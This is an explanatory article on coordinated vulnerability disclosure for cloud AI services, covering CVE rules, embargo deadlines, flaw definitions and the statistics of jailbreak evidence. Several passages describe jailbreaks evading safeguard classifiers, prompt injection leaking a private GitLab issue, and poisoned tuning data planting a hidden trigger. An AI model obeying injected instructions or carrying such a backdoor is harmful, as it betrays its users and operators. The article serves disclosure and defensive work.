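# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for AI models and systems: how cloud providers report and handle flaws

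## Coordinated disclosure in ordinary software, and the parts of a cloud AI service

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is a procedure for handling security weaknesses in software, hardware and online services. Someone who discovers a weakness reports it privately to whoever can fix it, both sides agree on a period for the fix, and then they disclose the weakness publicly. The procedure was developed for ordinary software, long before companies sold access to large AI models, and cloud AI providers have inherited most of its roles and deadlines.

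Coordinated disclosure exists because the finder (the person or organisation that discovers a flaw) knows about it before the vendor (the organisation responsible for the product and its repair). If the finder stays silent, the vendor has no reason to write a fix, and users remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. If the finder publishes at once, attackers learn the details on the same day as the vendor, before users have a fix to install. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* makes a similar argument, noting that vendors are not the only ones who can discover flaws in their products, and that knowledge of a flaw favours attackers when the people running the software can do nothing about it.

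CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has acted as a coordinator since 1988, passing reports between finders and vendors as a third party. A coordinator matters most when a vendor does not answer or when many vendors share a flaw. In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing every vulnerability it received 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). The Defense Department funded the centre at the time (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline but allows earlier or later publication, for instance when attackers already exploit the flaw or when the fix requires a change to an established technical standard. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also coordinates cases. From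 2020 it sponsored VINCE, a case-handling platform hosted by CERT/CC, and on 17 September 2026 it launched a successor under its own management (SC Media, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*).

Two international standards cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors receive vulnerability reports and release information about fixes. Its current second edition was published in 2018 (ISO, 2018), and ISO confirmed it in 2024 but now lists it for revision. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps in between, when vendors process and repair potential vulnerabilities. Its current second edition dates from October 2019 (IEC, 2019). A third edition, now in working draft, adds disclosure to the title alongside handling and widens the scope from vendors to anyone who handles vulnerabilities, so the two standards may not remain divided in this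 way.

### From discovery to publication

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts ISO/IEC 30111 into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Real cases do not always follow that order, and CERT/CC notes that phases can recur because each organisation that receives a report may have to check it independently. The fullest recent advice on what vendors should do during this process is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security bodies of Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

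The finder discovers the flaw and usually reports it privately, although CERT/CC defines a separate role, the reporter, for someone who passes on another person's discovery. CISA and its partners want the vendor to prepare for reports by publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy. The policy should say which systems a finder may test, which actions are prohibited (copying or deleting data, for example) and what a report must contain at a minimum, such as a summary of the flaw or a proof of concept. It should also offer "safe harbour", a promise that the vendor regards good-faith research as authorised and will not take legal action over it. A text file called security.txt on the vendor's website gives finders the contact details in a standard format.

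Unclear reporting channels can leave warnings unanswered, as happened at CISA. In May 2026 the agency learned from an investigative reporter that keys to its own Amazon cloud accounts were in a public code repository. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, had found them and sent nine notification emails without getting an answer, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). One attempt went through CISA's vulnerability disclosure platform, which the agency had meant for flaws affecting the broader community, not its own systems. CISA conceded that its channels "were not well defined".

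The vendor should acknowledge a report within a set time, and CISA suggests two to three business days. The agencies also advise keeping such reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. The vendor then validates the report by checking that it is accurate and that the flaw puts users of the product at risk. A coordinator that has received the report also validates it. Both then rate the flaw's severity and decide how urgently to treat it relative to other flaws in the queue. The agencies warn vendors not to assume in these judgments that customers have followed all the advice on secure configuration and are therefore at less risk.

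The vendor develops the fix, which is ideally a patch but can also be a configuration change or an additional security control. A coordinator may help devise workarounds. CISA and its partners recommend showing the fix to the finder before release, since the finder is well placed to test whether it works. They also want developers to search the rest of the product for the same mistake.

The vendor then writes an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, its root cause and its severity, lists the affected products and versions, states whether attackers have used the flaw, and explains what customers should do. The finder, vendor and coordinator may each publish, and CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets the goal that they do so simultaneously. Some vendors skip the advisory and ship a "silent fix", a repair that the release notes do not mention. The agencies advise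 against this because customers are far less likely to install an update if they do not know that it closes a security hole.

In the last phase, the deployer, which is CERT/CC's term for whoever runs the product, installs the patch. When customers run software on their own machines, they may install a patch weeks or months after its release. A cloud provider runs the service it sells, so it is both vendor and deployer and can often fix the service for everyone without customers having to do anything.

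### Identifiers and severity scores

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue (CVE), started in 1999, gives each recorded vulnerability an identifier so that vendors, finders and customers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The identifier consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. The catalogue covers exploitable weaknesses in software, firmware, hardware or service components that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means that secrets leak, someone tampers with data, or the system stops working.

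Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue the identifiers, each within its own scope. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give an example from open-source software. A flaw in an Apache Software Foundation project goes to the foundation first, and an appeal can then go to MITRE, the non-profit corporation that manages the catalogue. Vendors often act as CNAs for their own products, and CISA encourages more of them to apply, arguing that they are best placed to describe their own flaws. The agency also wants vendors to assign identifiers to flaws that their own staff discover. If neither the finder nor the vendor is a CNA, the finder can request an identifier from the CVE Program.

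An identifier does not mean that technical information has been published or that a security update is available. *From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026), an article by the law firm Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners, treats these as three separate events, which readers of security news tend to confuse. A report does not automatically lead to an identifier, and a CNA can assign one while the public entry is still blank. Cloud services fit the CVE system less well than installed software does, and CVE entries for them have been rare.

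The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), now in version 4.0, which is maintained by FIRST, an association of security teams. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network or needs physical access, whether the attack requires an account or some action by a legitimate user, and how much it would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. The abbreviated answers form a "vector string", which a published method converts into a number from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The string is often more useful than the number, because two flaws with the same score can call for quite different precautions.

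CVSS does not specify what to do next. CISA and its partners point to systems such as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) for that decision. CISA uses SSVC to prioritize repairs in US civilian agencies.

### The embargo and its deadline

The parties keep the flaw confidential between the private report and publication, a period called the embargo. Its length is negotiable, but many finders state a deadline in their first message because a vendor without one can put off the repair indefinitely. The best-known deadline is 90 days, which Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, popularized. CERT/CC uses 45 days. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left the timeline open by default for flaws the company finds in other firms' software, though OpenAI reserved the right to publish when the public interest calls for it.

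Shorter deadlines are starting to replace the customary 90 days. From 2021 Project Zero gave vendors up to 90 days to produce a fix, then waited another 30 days before releasing the details so that users had time to install it. In November 2026 the team dropped the extra 30 days. It now publishes 90 days after its report whether or not a fix exists, and it will cut the period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Exceptions remain for flaws that attackers already exploit, for flaws whose details others have published, and for vendors that ask for publication. In rare cases, vendors may still get more time for hardware flaws. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models and uses them to search other organisations' software for flaws, will also shorten its 90-day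 deadline. For reports from 1 January 2027 it will allow 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

The reason both organisations give is that an embargo protects users only while nobody else knows of the flaw, and language models have made it easier for others to find it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Anand also used a language model to turn published security patches for React, a common web framework, into a working attack in half an hour, a job that used to take experienced engineers days. These anecdotes cannot establish how often rediscovery happens, but they agree with what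 larger finders report from their own caseloads. Anthropic sees more rediscovery as models improve, and Project Zero finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year.

A longer embargo gives outsiders more time to find the flaw independently. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance each day that an outsider finds it. The chance that at least one does so during an embargo of *T* days is then 1 − 0.99^*T*, or about 26% for 30 days and 60% for 90. The benefit of a short deadline therefore grows with the rate of rediscovery. The risk of a short deadline depends on how long the vendor takes to repair the flaw. If a repair takes 60 days and the finder publishes after 30, attackers have the details for a month before users have a patch.

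Vendors raised this worry when Project Zero consulted them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, they added that a harsh deadline could push them to fix Project Zero's findings before more severe ones from other people, and that some vendors might give up trying. Project Zero responded by phasing the change in over more than a year. Its critics doubt that the change will ease the bottleneck. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". The same article cites the firm VulnCheck's count of 100,000 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. Whether the shorter deadlines help will depend on how much faster vendors become, and there is no evidence on that yet because the 30-day rules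 are not in force.

Project Zero gives vendors the same deadline for every flaw, arguing that a flaw's severity affects how much damage it can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for more severe flaws. The practical difference is small because Project Zero reports only flaws it already considers substantial, so adjusting its deadlines by severity would make little difference.

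### Several vendors at once

Many flaws are in code or designs that several vendors share, so each affected vendor has to validate the report, write its own fix and agree to a common disclosure date. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), published on 16 November, describes archive tools, packaging systems and other programs that compared file names differently from Apple's file system. The programs came from different companies, several of which assigned CVE identifiers and issued patches for the same underlying mistake.

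Disclosure is harder to coordinate when a flaw affects several vendors, and the finder may not know who they all are. Vendors also work at different speeds, and as soon as one releases a patch, attackers can study it and target products that don't have one yet. CISA warns that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak, even by accident. Outsiders can also end an embargo by publishing the flaw themselves. The Decoder reports that when the researcher Hyunwoo Kim arranged a five-day embargo with the makers of several versions of Linux, third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any version had a patch ready.

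Vendors may also supply components to other vendors. A chip maker may fix its driver promptly, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone maker includes the fix in an update and they install it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the first part of this delay the upstream gap and argues that it significantly prolongs the life of a vulnerability. In response, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that it has filed a report, without technical details, about a week after filing it, so that companies that use the component know a fix is on its way.

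A separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5895, covers multi-party cases. According to BSI's *Multi-party coordinated vulnerability disclosure and handling*, the report divides vendors into three types: coordinating, mitigating and dependent. The distinction is useful for cloud AI because a single service commonly combines the work of several companies.

### The layers of a cloud AI service

A customer who sends a prompt to an AI model in the cloud uses a stack of separate parts. The bottom layer consists of processors built for AI calculations, the servers and networks around them, and the low-level software that drives this hardware. Serving software runs on top of that layer. It loads the model, queues requests from many customers and returns the answers. Much of the serving software is ordinary code with ordinary bugs. Cattell and colleagues cite CVE entries for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch,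 three open-source libraries that many AI systems rely on.

Many providers also sell tuning, the further training of an existing model on a customer's own data. The tuning pipeline takes in the data, runs the training and stores the result, and must keep each tenant (a customer who shares the platform with others) separate from the rest. The model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how it responds. Safeguards are measures that stop the model from giving harmful help. Some are built into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs, called classifiers, that examine prompts or answers and block some of them. The top layer is the application, such as a customer-service assistant, with its own instructions, documents and connections to other software.

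Control over these layers depends on whose model it is. Google serves its own Gemini models from its own cloud, while Amazon hosts models from other developers, including Anthropic, through its Bedrock service. The exact division of control between host and developer varies by contract, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Layer | Provider serves its own model | Provider hosts another company's model |
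|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Provider, often with chips and drivers from outside suppliers | Same |
| Serving software | Provider, including the open-source parts it chooses | Mostly the provider; the developer may supply or approve some parts |
| Tuning pipeline | Provider runs it; the customer supplies the data | Provider usually runs it; the developer decides whether customers may tune its model |
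| Model weights | Provider | Developer decides on changes; the provider stores and runs a copy |
| Safeguards | Provider; customers may adjust some settings | Developer for refusal training; either or both for classifiers |
| Application | Customer, or the provider if it sells a finished product | Same |

Models with openly released weights are a partial exception, since the licence usually allows a host to alter its own copy. The host of a closed model can patch a faulty library in its serving software the same day, but if the fault lies in what the model has learned, a lasting repair may require retraining, which only the developer can do. In the meantime, the host can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model.

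How far a flaw spreads also depends on which layer it is in. A mistake in one provider's tuning pipeline affects that provider's tenants, but a weakness in the weights is present wherever the model is used. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that such a weakness could recur in dozens of products built on the same technology. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute, says there that people who report AI flaws often contact a single vendor and do not check whether others have the same weakness.

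### Four positions for a cloud provider

A cloud provider can also be a finder. Google, which sells cloud services, runs the Project Zero security research team, and any provider's security staff may come across a flaw in a competitor's platform or in another developer's model. The provider then chooses whom to tell and what deadline to set, but depends on the other company to fix the flaw.

A cloud provider is a vendor whenever the flaw lies in something it controls, which covers most of the stack when it serves its own model. It then owes the finder an acknowledgement, a fix and an account of what went wrong. The advice from CISA and its partners explicitly addresses online service providers as well as software manufacturers.

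When a provider hosts another company's model, customers may well report misbehaviour to the provider, which bills them, even though the developer controls the weights. The categories in ISO/IEC TR 5895 describe the provider's role better than "vendor" alone. The provider is a dependent vendor for the weights, and also a mitigating vendor if it can block the harmful behaviour with its own filter.

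Finally, the provider is itself a deployer of other suppliers' hardware and software. It buys chips, runs the chip makers' drivers and builds on open-source libraries. When one of these has a flaw, the provider waits for the supplier's advisory and then installs the fix across its data centres. Until it does, its own customers remain exposed to a flaw that they cannot see and usually cannot fix.

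## What counts as a flaw in a model or its design, and how a report proves it

The layer in which a flaw sits affects who can repair it and largely determines whether the procedures for ordinary vulnerabilities apply. Those procedures rest on the CVE catalogue's test of harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) also treat conditions that let someone violate a stated or implied security policy as vulnerabilities, which leaves some room to argue about what qualifies. This definition fits coding errors well, but it fits design choices, learned weaknesses and gaps in safeguards progressively less well.

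### Where flaws sit

A coding error in the platform is the simplest case. Some file formats for model weights can contain executable code. If the serving software loads such a file without precautions, whoever supplied it can run their own program on the provider's server. This puts all three security properties at risk, so the usual definition plainly applies. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* attributes this kind of flaw to the software that loads the file, because switching to a safer format removes the danger without changing the model.

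An architectural flaw can exist even when every line of code works as intended. Suppose a tuning service by default lets each training job read all of a customer's storage, when the job needs only one folder. Anyone who takes over a single job can then read everything. Under the CVE rules, CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorised user has made to a safe default. The example therefore qualifies if the default is insecure, and vendors can disagree about that. Practice was also not quite settled in January 2025, months after the rules took effect, when the CVE Board (2025) still listed a vote on letting CNAs assign identifiers for insecure defaults as a future topic.

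Weaknesses learned in training fit the definition only in part. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to get malicious files past Cylance's malware detector, which relied on machine learning. The detector's code ran correctly, but its training had left a blind spot. CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about the flaw, but it never received a CVE identifier. A comparable weakness in Proofpoint's email filter did. Outsiders could use the scores the filter exposed to build an imitation of its model and search that imitation for weak points. Proofpoint responded by exposing less information. Cattell and colleagues cite both cases as evidence that the existing system lacks precedents for judging such flaws. Other learned weaknesses, such as a hiring model's bias against one group, fall outside the definition because they harm people without compromising the system's security.

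A gap in the safeguards is the hardest case. A classifier may block a dangerous request in one wording and let it through in another. The answer could help someone commit a crime, but the provider's data remain secret and intact and the service stays up, so the usual definition does not cover most jailbreaks. It can cover one that makes an assistant reveal a user's private email. The CVE rules advise CNAs not to treat evasion of a detector as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so. On a literal reading, if a provider advertises a filter against a particular kind of request, some failures of that filter are eligible for an identifier.

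### How the CVE programme treats AI flaws

The rules forbid CNAs to assign or refuse an identifier solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. An AI flaw must meet the same definition as any other, and a cloud service is not automatically exempt. The vendor usually decides first, because the CNA with the most appropriate scope has the right of first refusal. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees other CNAs and must judge for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If the flaw is still confidential, the finder must use the programme's dispute procedure.

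The vendor's policy therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI (2025) became a CNA for its products and published a policy that excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other unsafe model behaviour, which it wants people to report through separate channels. It also generally assigns no identifiers to misconfigurations or to flaws on its own servers. A customer who uses an OpenAI model over the internet will thus rarely see a CVE entry for a flaw in it, even if an ordinary coding error caused the flaw. A practical argument for this policy is that customers have no patch to install. But the CVE rules recommend disclosure and an identifier when a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or when people outside the vendor must act or assess their risk. The second condition covers a customer whose data may have leaked before the repair.

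The programme has been trying to write more specific guidance. Its AI working group asked members which cases deserved an identifier and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to the minutes of the CVE Program (2025) for 22 January. By October the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release products with AI in them. It told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The draft concentrated on unsafe loading of model files and on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text that it reads as data. Board members were still discussing whether to publish the draft as a white paper or a blog post. The programme's more recent AI work concerns vulnerabilities that AI systems find in other software, the subject of a July 2026 forum.

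A flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, shows how the application-centred approach works. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a confidential item in a project's task list. The entry reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* names GitLab as the affected product and lists the versions that need an update, so customers can act on it. They would have learned much less from an entry for the underlying language model, because the damage depended on the private data GitLab had connected it to.

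NVIDIA argues that this approach should be the general rule. It proposes two tests for a CVE entry on a model: whether the model has failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users fix it. NVIDIA thinks almost all cases fail both tests. Any model open to unlimited queries is susceptible to weight extraction or adversarial prompts, so an entry would only repeat what everyone already knows. NVIDIA allows one exception for deliberate poisoning of the training data, where an attacker plants a hidden trigger in a particular set of weights, because users can identify that specific file and stop using it.

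The argument works for whole classes of attack. It is weaker for a jailbreak that often succeeds against one version of a model but hardly ever against the next, because the problem is then specific to a version and users would benefit from knowing which one they have. NVIDIA supplies chips and software to the AI industry, so it has a stake in which flaws get identifiers, although its rule would direct them towards frameworks and applications, which it also makes.

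### What CERT/CC has learned from AI cases

The Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent, has been asking for years how far its procedures extend to machine learning. In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), a presentation, it asked what would follow if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. In the summer of 2023, the institute decided that it needed a dedicated AI Security Incident Response Team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). CERT/CC now reviews AI reports with that team.

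Its staff have found that the existing disclosure process is usable for AI flaws, but that too few flaws are reported through it. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team's work, told Carnegie Mellon University that many AI flaws have probably gone unreported because there was no formal structure for reporting them. This is her professional judgment, and an actual count would be difficult to obtain. She also expects CERT/CC to issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes when a flaw affects several products. She was an adviser to FLARE-AI, the reporting platform that the university was announcing.

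McIlvenny sees a weakness shared by several products as a reason to warn all their makers, while NVIDIA sees one common to all models as a reason not to issue a CVE identifier. Both can be right if NVIDIA's position concerns a general susceptibility and McIlvenny's concerns a particular weakness that products inherit from the same model. The finder has to test more than one model to tell which of these a report describes. CERT/CC can also publish a vulnerability note to warn people without settling whether the flaw should get a CVE identifier, as it did for Cylance.

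### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose replacing the security definition with a broader one. In their process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a flaw is any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Bias, unsafe answers and unreliable results can all qualify, even if no attacker is involved. The standard for judging them is the model card, where the developer describes the model's purpose and limits.

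The card's statement of intent should contain a short mission statement and as many precise performance measures as possible. The vendor of an image generator might promise there that its pictures are safe for children and free of demographic bias. The scope section mainly lists known problems that the vendor does not plan to or cannot solve within the next year. A developer could write that its language model has no protections and that prompt injection is therefore out of scope.

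The paper proposes cards for whole systems as well as for single models, which matters for cloud services. In its example, a system combines a language model that can produce hate speech with a detector that blocks it. The model's card lists the risk, and the system's card states that the system blocks such output. If hate speech still reaches a user, the system has a flaw, but the language model itself has behaved as documented. A host that adds its own filter to another company's model would likewise be making its own claim about what the system blocks.

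A finder submits at least one sample input with the output the model should not have produced, and explains which part of the model card the output contradicts. The vendor first checks whether the samples support the claim, and can reject the report on technical grounds if they do not. It then decides whether the behaviour violates the model's stated intent and is within scope. If a report passes both checks but rests on incomplete or skewed data, the vendor can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds.

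The finder can appeal any rejection to a panel of independent adjudicators. Cattell and colleagues consider this panel the main component of the process, because often only the vendor has the data to verify a flaw. A vendor might claim that its system operates within normal error rates but decline to show the figures. The panel could inspect them confidentially and either uphold the rejection or recognise the flaw. Similar appeals already exist for CVE decisions and on commercial bug bounty platforms. Cattell and colleagues expect that most cases would never reach the panel.

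The process depends on how complete the model card is. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with the one for an early model from the French developer Mistral, which they call sparse and incomplete for this purpose. Mistral meant its model as a base for other companies to build on, and that stated intent alone excludes many flaws that would be reportable in other models. Developers therefore have an incentive to promise little, because publishing exact error rates gives finders something to measure the model against. The proposal requires a complete card but has no means of enforcing this.

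A "common use" clause would partly offset this. Once a use of a general-purpose model passes some threshold, such as a certain share of users, flaws in that use become reportable even if the model card never mentioned it. The panel could also recommend publishing an out-of-scope problem that has serious effects. But the proposal doesn't set the threshold, and outsiders would depend on the vendor's usage figures to know whether a use had crossed it.

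Cattell later wrote on AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* page that the paper says little about drawbacks "mostly because it's untested". He and his colleagues tried parts of the process at Generative Red Team 2, a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. Participants received model cards and submitted statistical reports, vendors answered them, and independent experts mediated disputes. Because this was an organised event with a cooperative vendor, it does not show how a developer would behave when a report threatens a commercial product.

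### Why the evidence is statistical

A finder can usually demonstrate an ordinary software bug by triggering it once, since the same input produces the same failure. But a language model normally chooses each word, or part of a word, partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. Developers also expect some errors. The maker of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one missed message, as Cattell and colleagues point out, but a repeatable method of getting spam through is worth reporting.

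The amount of evidence a report needs depends on its claim. If a model reveals another tenant's confidential document, one verified instance is enough, because the acceptable number is zero. If the model card specifies an error rate, the finder has to show that the actual rate is higher. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose card specifies that it misses 10% of malicious files. Suppose a finder tests 100 such files and the detector misses 12. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 20%, so the result is consistent with the card. If the detector misses 120 of 1,000, the observed rate is still 12%, but the interval narrows to between 10.1% and 14.2%, which is evidence that the true rate is above 10%.

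These figures use the Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a rate from a limited number of attempts. For an observed rate *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts. The observed success rate is 30%, and the formula gives an interval of about 18% to 45%. The finder has shown beyond reasonable doubt that the problem is real and frequent, but should not report 30% as the model's exact rate. If a second person gets 8 successes in 40 attempts, the two results do not conflict.

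Now the developer changes the safeguards, and a new test produces no successes in 40 attempts. The change clearly had an effect, because a jailbreak that still worked 30% of the time would fail 40 times in a row in less than one in a million such tests. But the upper end of the Wilson interval is now *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or nearly 9%, so the flaw may persist at a lower rate. If the true rate were 5%, a test of 40 attempts would miss it about one time in eight.

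To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 attempts without a success. This is the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, where 0.99^*n* is the chance of no successes in *n* attempts at a rate of 1%. The calculation considers only how high the rate could be. On the same basis, 0 successes in 40 attempts rules out rates above about 7%. The slightly stricter Wilson interval would require about 380 attempts instead of 300. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who can try a prompt 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, unless the provider notices and stops them.

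All of this holds only if the attempts are independent and the finder has not picked which results to report. Forty repetitions of one prompt measure that prompt's success rate but give little evidence about other wordings. If the finder has set the model's randomness close to zero, 40 near-identical answers are closer to one observation than to 40.

Even an honest finder can overstate a flaw by testing many prompts and reporting only the most successful one. If a finder tries 100 prompts 40 times each, and each has a true success rate of 5%, there is a 75% chance that at least one will succeed six or more times, an apparent rate of 15% or higher. If the finder reports only that prompt, the vendor will probably measure a lower rate when repeating the test and may suspect exaggeration. The finder can avoid this by running the chosen prompt again from scratch and reporting the second count.

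Grading the answers also introduces errors. If an automated grader wrongly marks 5% of harmless answers as harmful, 40 attempts against a model with no flaw will produce two false "successes" on average. More attempts would not correct this, so a person needs to check the answers the grader flags.

### What a usable report states

The report has to identify the exact model version. Providers can change a hosted model without telling customers, and Cattell and colleagues note that once a vendor has fixed such a service, outsiders can't reproduce the problem. If the provider displays no version number, the date and time of each attempt are the best substitute. The report should also name the host, because two cloud providers may serve the same weights behind different filters. If a prompt works on one host but fails on the other, that suggests the second host's filter is blocking it and the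 weakness may still be in the weights.

For the same reason, the report should include the settings, such as the degree of randomness, the standing instructions given to the model, any connected tools and whether each attempt began a new conversation. Finders should test the live service where its rules permit. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, criticises attacks on machine learning that ignore real-world obstacles such as gaining access to the system, and calls for more effort to supply working exploits in disclosures.

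The report must count failed attempts as well as successful ones and explain how the finder chose the prompts. The finder should set the success criterion before looking at the answers and make it specific enough for a stranger to apply. "The model gave unsafe advice" is too subjective. "The answer contained at least one correct step that the provider's usage policy prohibits" is better, provided that a qualified person checks for correctness. The vendor also needs the samples so that it can add them to its tests and rerun them on later versions, where an old flaw may return.

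Finally, the report should list the other models tested and the number of attempts on each. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard report templates, partly because failures can transfer between models and systems. The template that Cattell and colleagues sketched has fields for the vendor, the system, the type of flaw, its conflict with the model card and a set of samples. It has no separate fields for settings, number of attempts or other models, so a finder who followed it exactly could leave out much of what a vendor needs to reproduce the result.

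A complete report can be short. In July 2026, participants in a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) complained of long, machine-written reports full of duplicates and false positives, and one maintainer of open-source software asked for the minimum detail needed to understand and reproduce a problem. For a model flaw, the core of the report might be a few lines of results: 12 successes in 40 new conversations with a named version on a named host, at default settings, judged by two people against a written criterion; 9 in 40 on a second model; and 0 in 40 on a third. Those counts would justify contacting the developers of the first two models, but they would not show that the third is unaffected, because its true rate could still be as high as 9%.

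## How a cloud provider reports a flaw it finds in another company's AI platform

A cloud provider that finds a flaw in a competitor's AI platform often knows where to look because it has built something similar. For example, before Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023, it had its Cloud Vulnerability Research team search for weaknesses in Vertex AI, the platform on which Google Cloud's customers tune and run models. The team found previously unknown vulnerabilities, which Google fixed. The team then found similar vulnerabilities in another large cloud provider's tuning architecture and reported them.

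Venables (2024) gave this account in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* when he was Google Cloud's chief information security officer. He does not name the other provider, describe the flaws or say when the team reported them. It is also slightly unclear how many providers received the report, because he quotes the team as writing about one "large cloud provider" in one place and "similar cloud providers" in another. He refers readers to the team's post on Google's Bug Hunters site for the findings and the changes Google made to its architecture. *Protecting Large Language Models*, a post there on Google's Vertex AI research, is presented by Google as material that outside researchers can learn from and use to find new vulnerabilities.

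Venables's article appeared on 15 October 2024, ten months after the Gemini launch. The embargo covered only part of that time, because it began when the other provider received the report.

The team used the other provider's standard disclosure process, which is also open to independent researchers. A competitor that reports this way can rely on the same safe harbour and list of permitted tests as they do. Researchers usually test whether a platform keeps its tenants apart by opening two accounts and treating one as the attacker and the other as the victim. If a tuning job in the first account can read a marker file in the second, the finder has proved the flaw without accessing a real customer's data. Venables does not describe the team's method, but a finder employed by a competitor has particular reason to work this way, since even accidental access to the other company's customer data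 would be hard to explain.

### What an attacker could gain from a tuning pipeline

Tuning changes how a model behaves, so a flaw in the tuning pipeline can compromise the model as well as the computers that run it. A tuning job needs access to the customer's examples (typically prompts paired with the desired answers), the developer's weights and the location where the new model will be stored. An attacker who takes over the job, or the account it runs under, gets the same access.

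The attacker could read the training examples, which are often confidential. Companies tune models on material that the original developer did not have, such as support conversations, medical notes or internal source code.

The attacker could also alter the examples or the finished model. A few added examples might teach the model to behave normally except when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The customer's tests would probably miss this, because nobody would think to include the phrase. Google (2023) accepted manipulated training data as a reportable flaw in its own products only if the model's output was used to change a victim's account or data. A report showing only that manipulated data made a chatbot give bad advice would not have qualified.

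Finally, the attacker could steal the tuned model, which is often a small file. Many platforms leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the serving software combines with them. In the common low-rank method, the platform replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are much smaller matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. One copy of the original model can thus serve many tenants, each with a separate adapter. The small size also lets a thief copy an adapter quickly, and if the original model's weights are public, the thief needs only the adapter to rebuild the customer's version.

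If the original weights are secret, they are worth far more than any one adapter. Google's 2023 rules covered attacks that extract the exact weights or architecture of a confidential model, but excluded approximate copies. A tuning job must use the exact weights, so it is one of the few processes that handle both those weights and a customer's material. When a cloud provider hosts another company's model, a flaw in the provider's pipeline can expose that company's weights, even though the company has little or no control over the pipeline.

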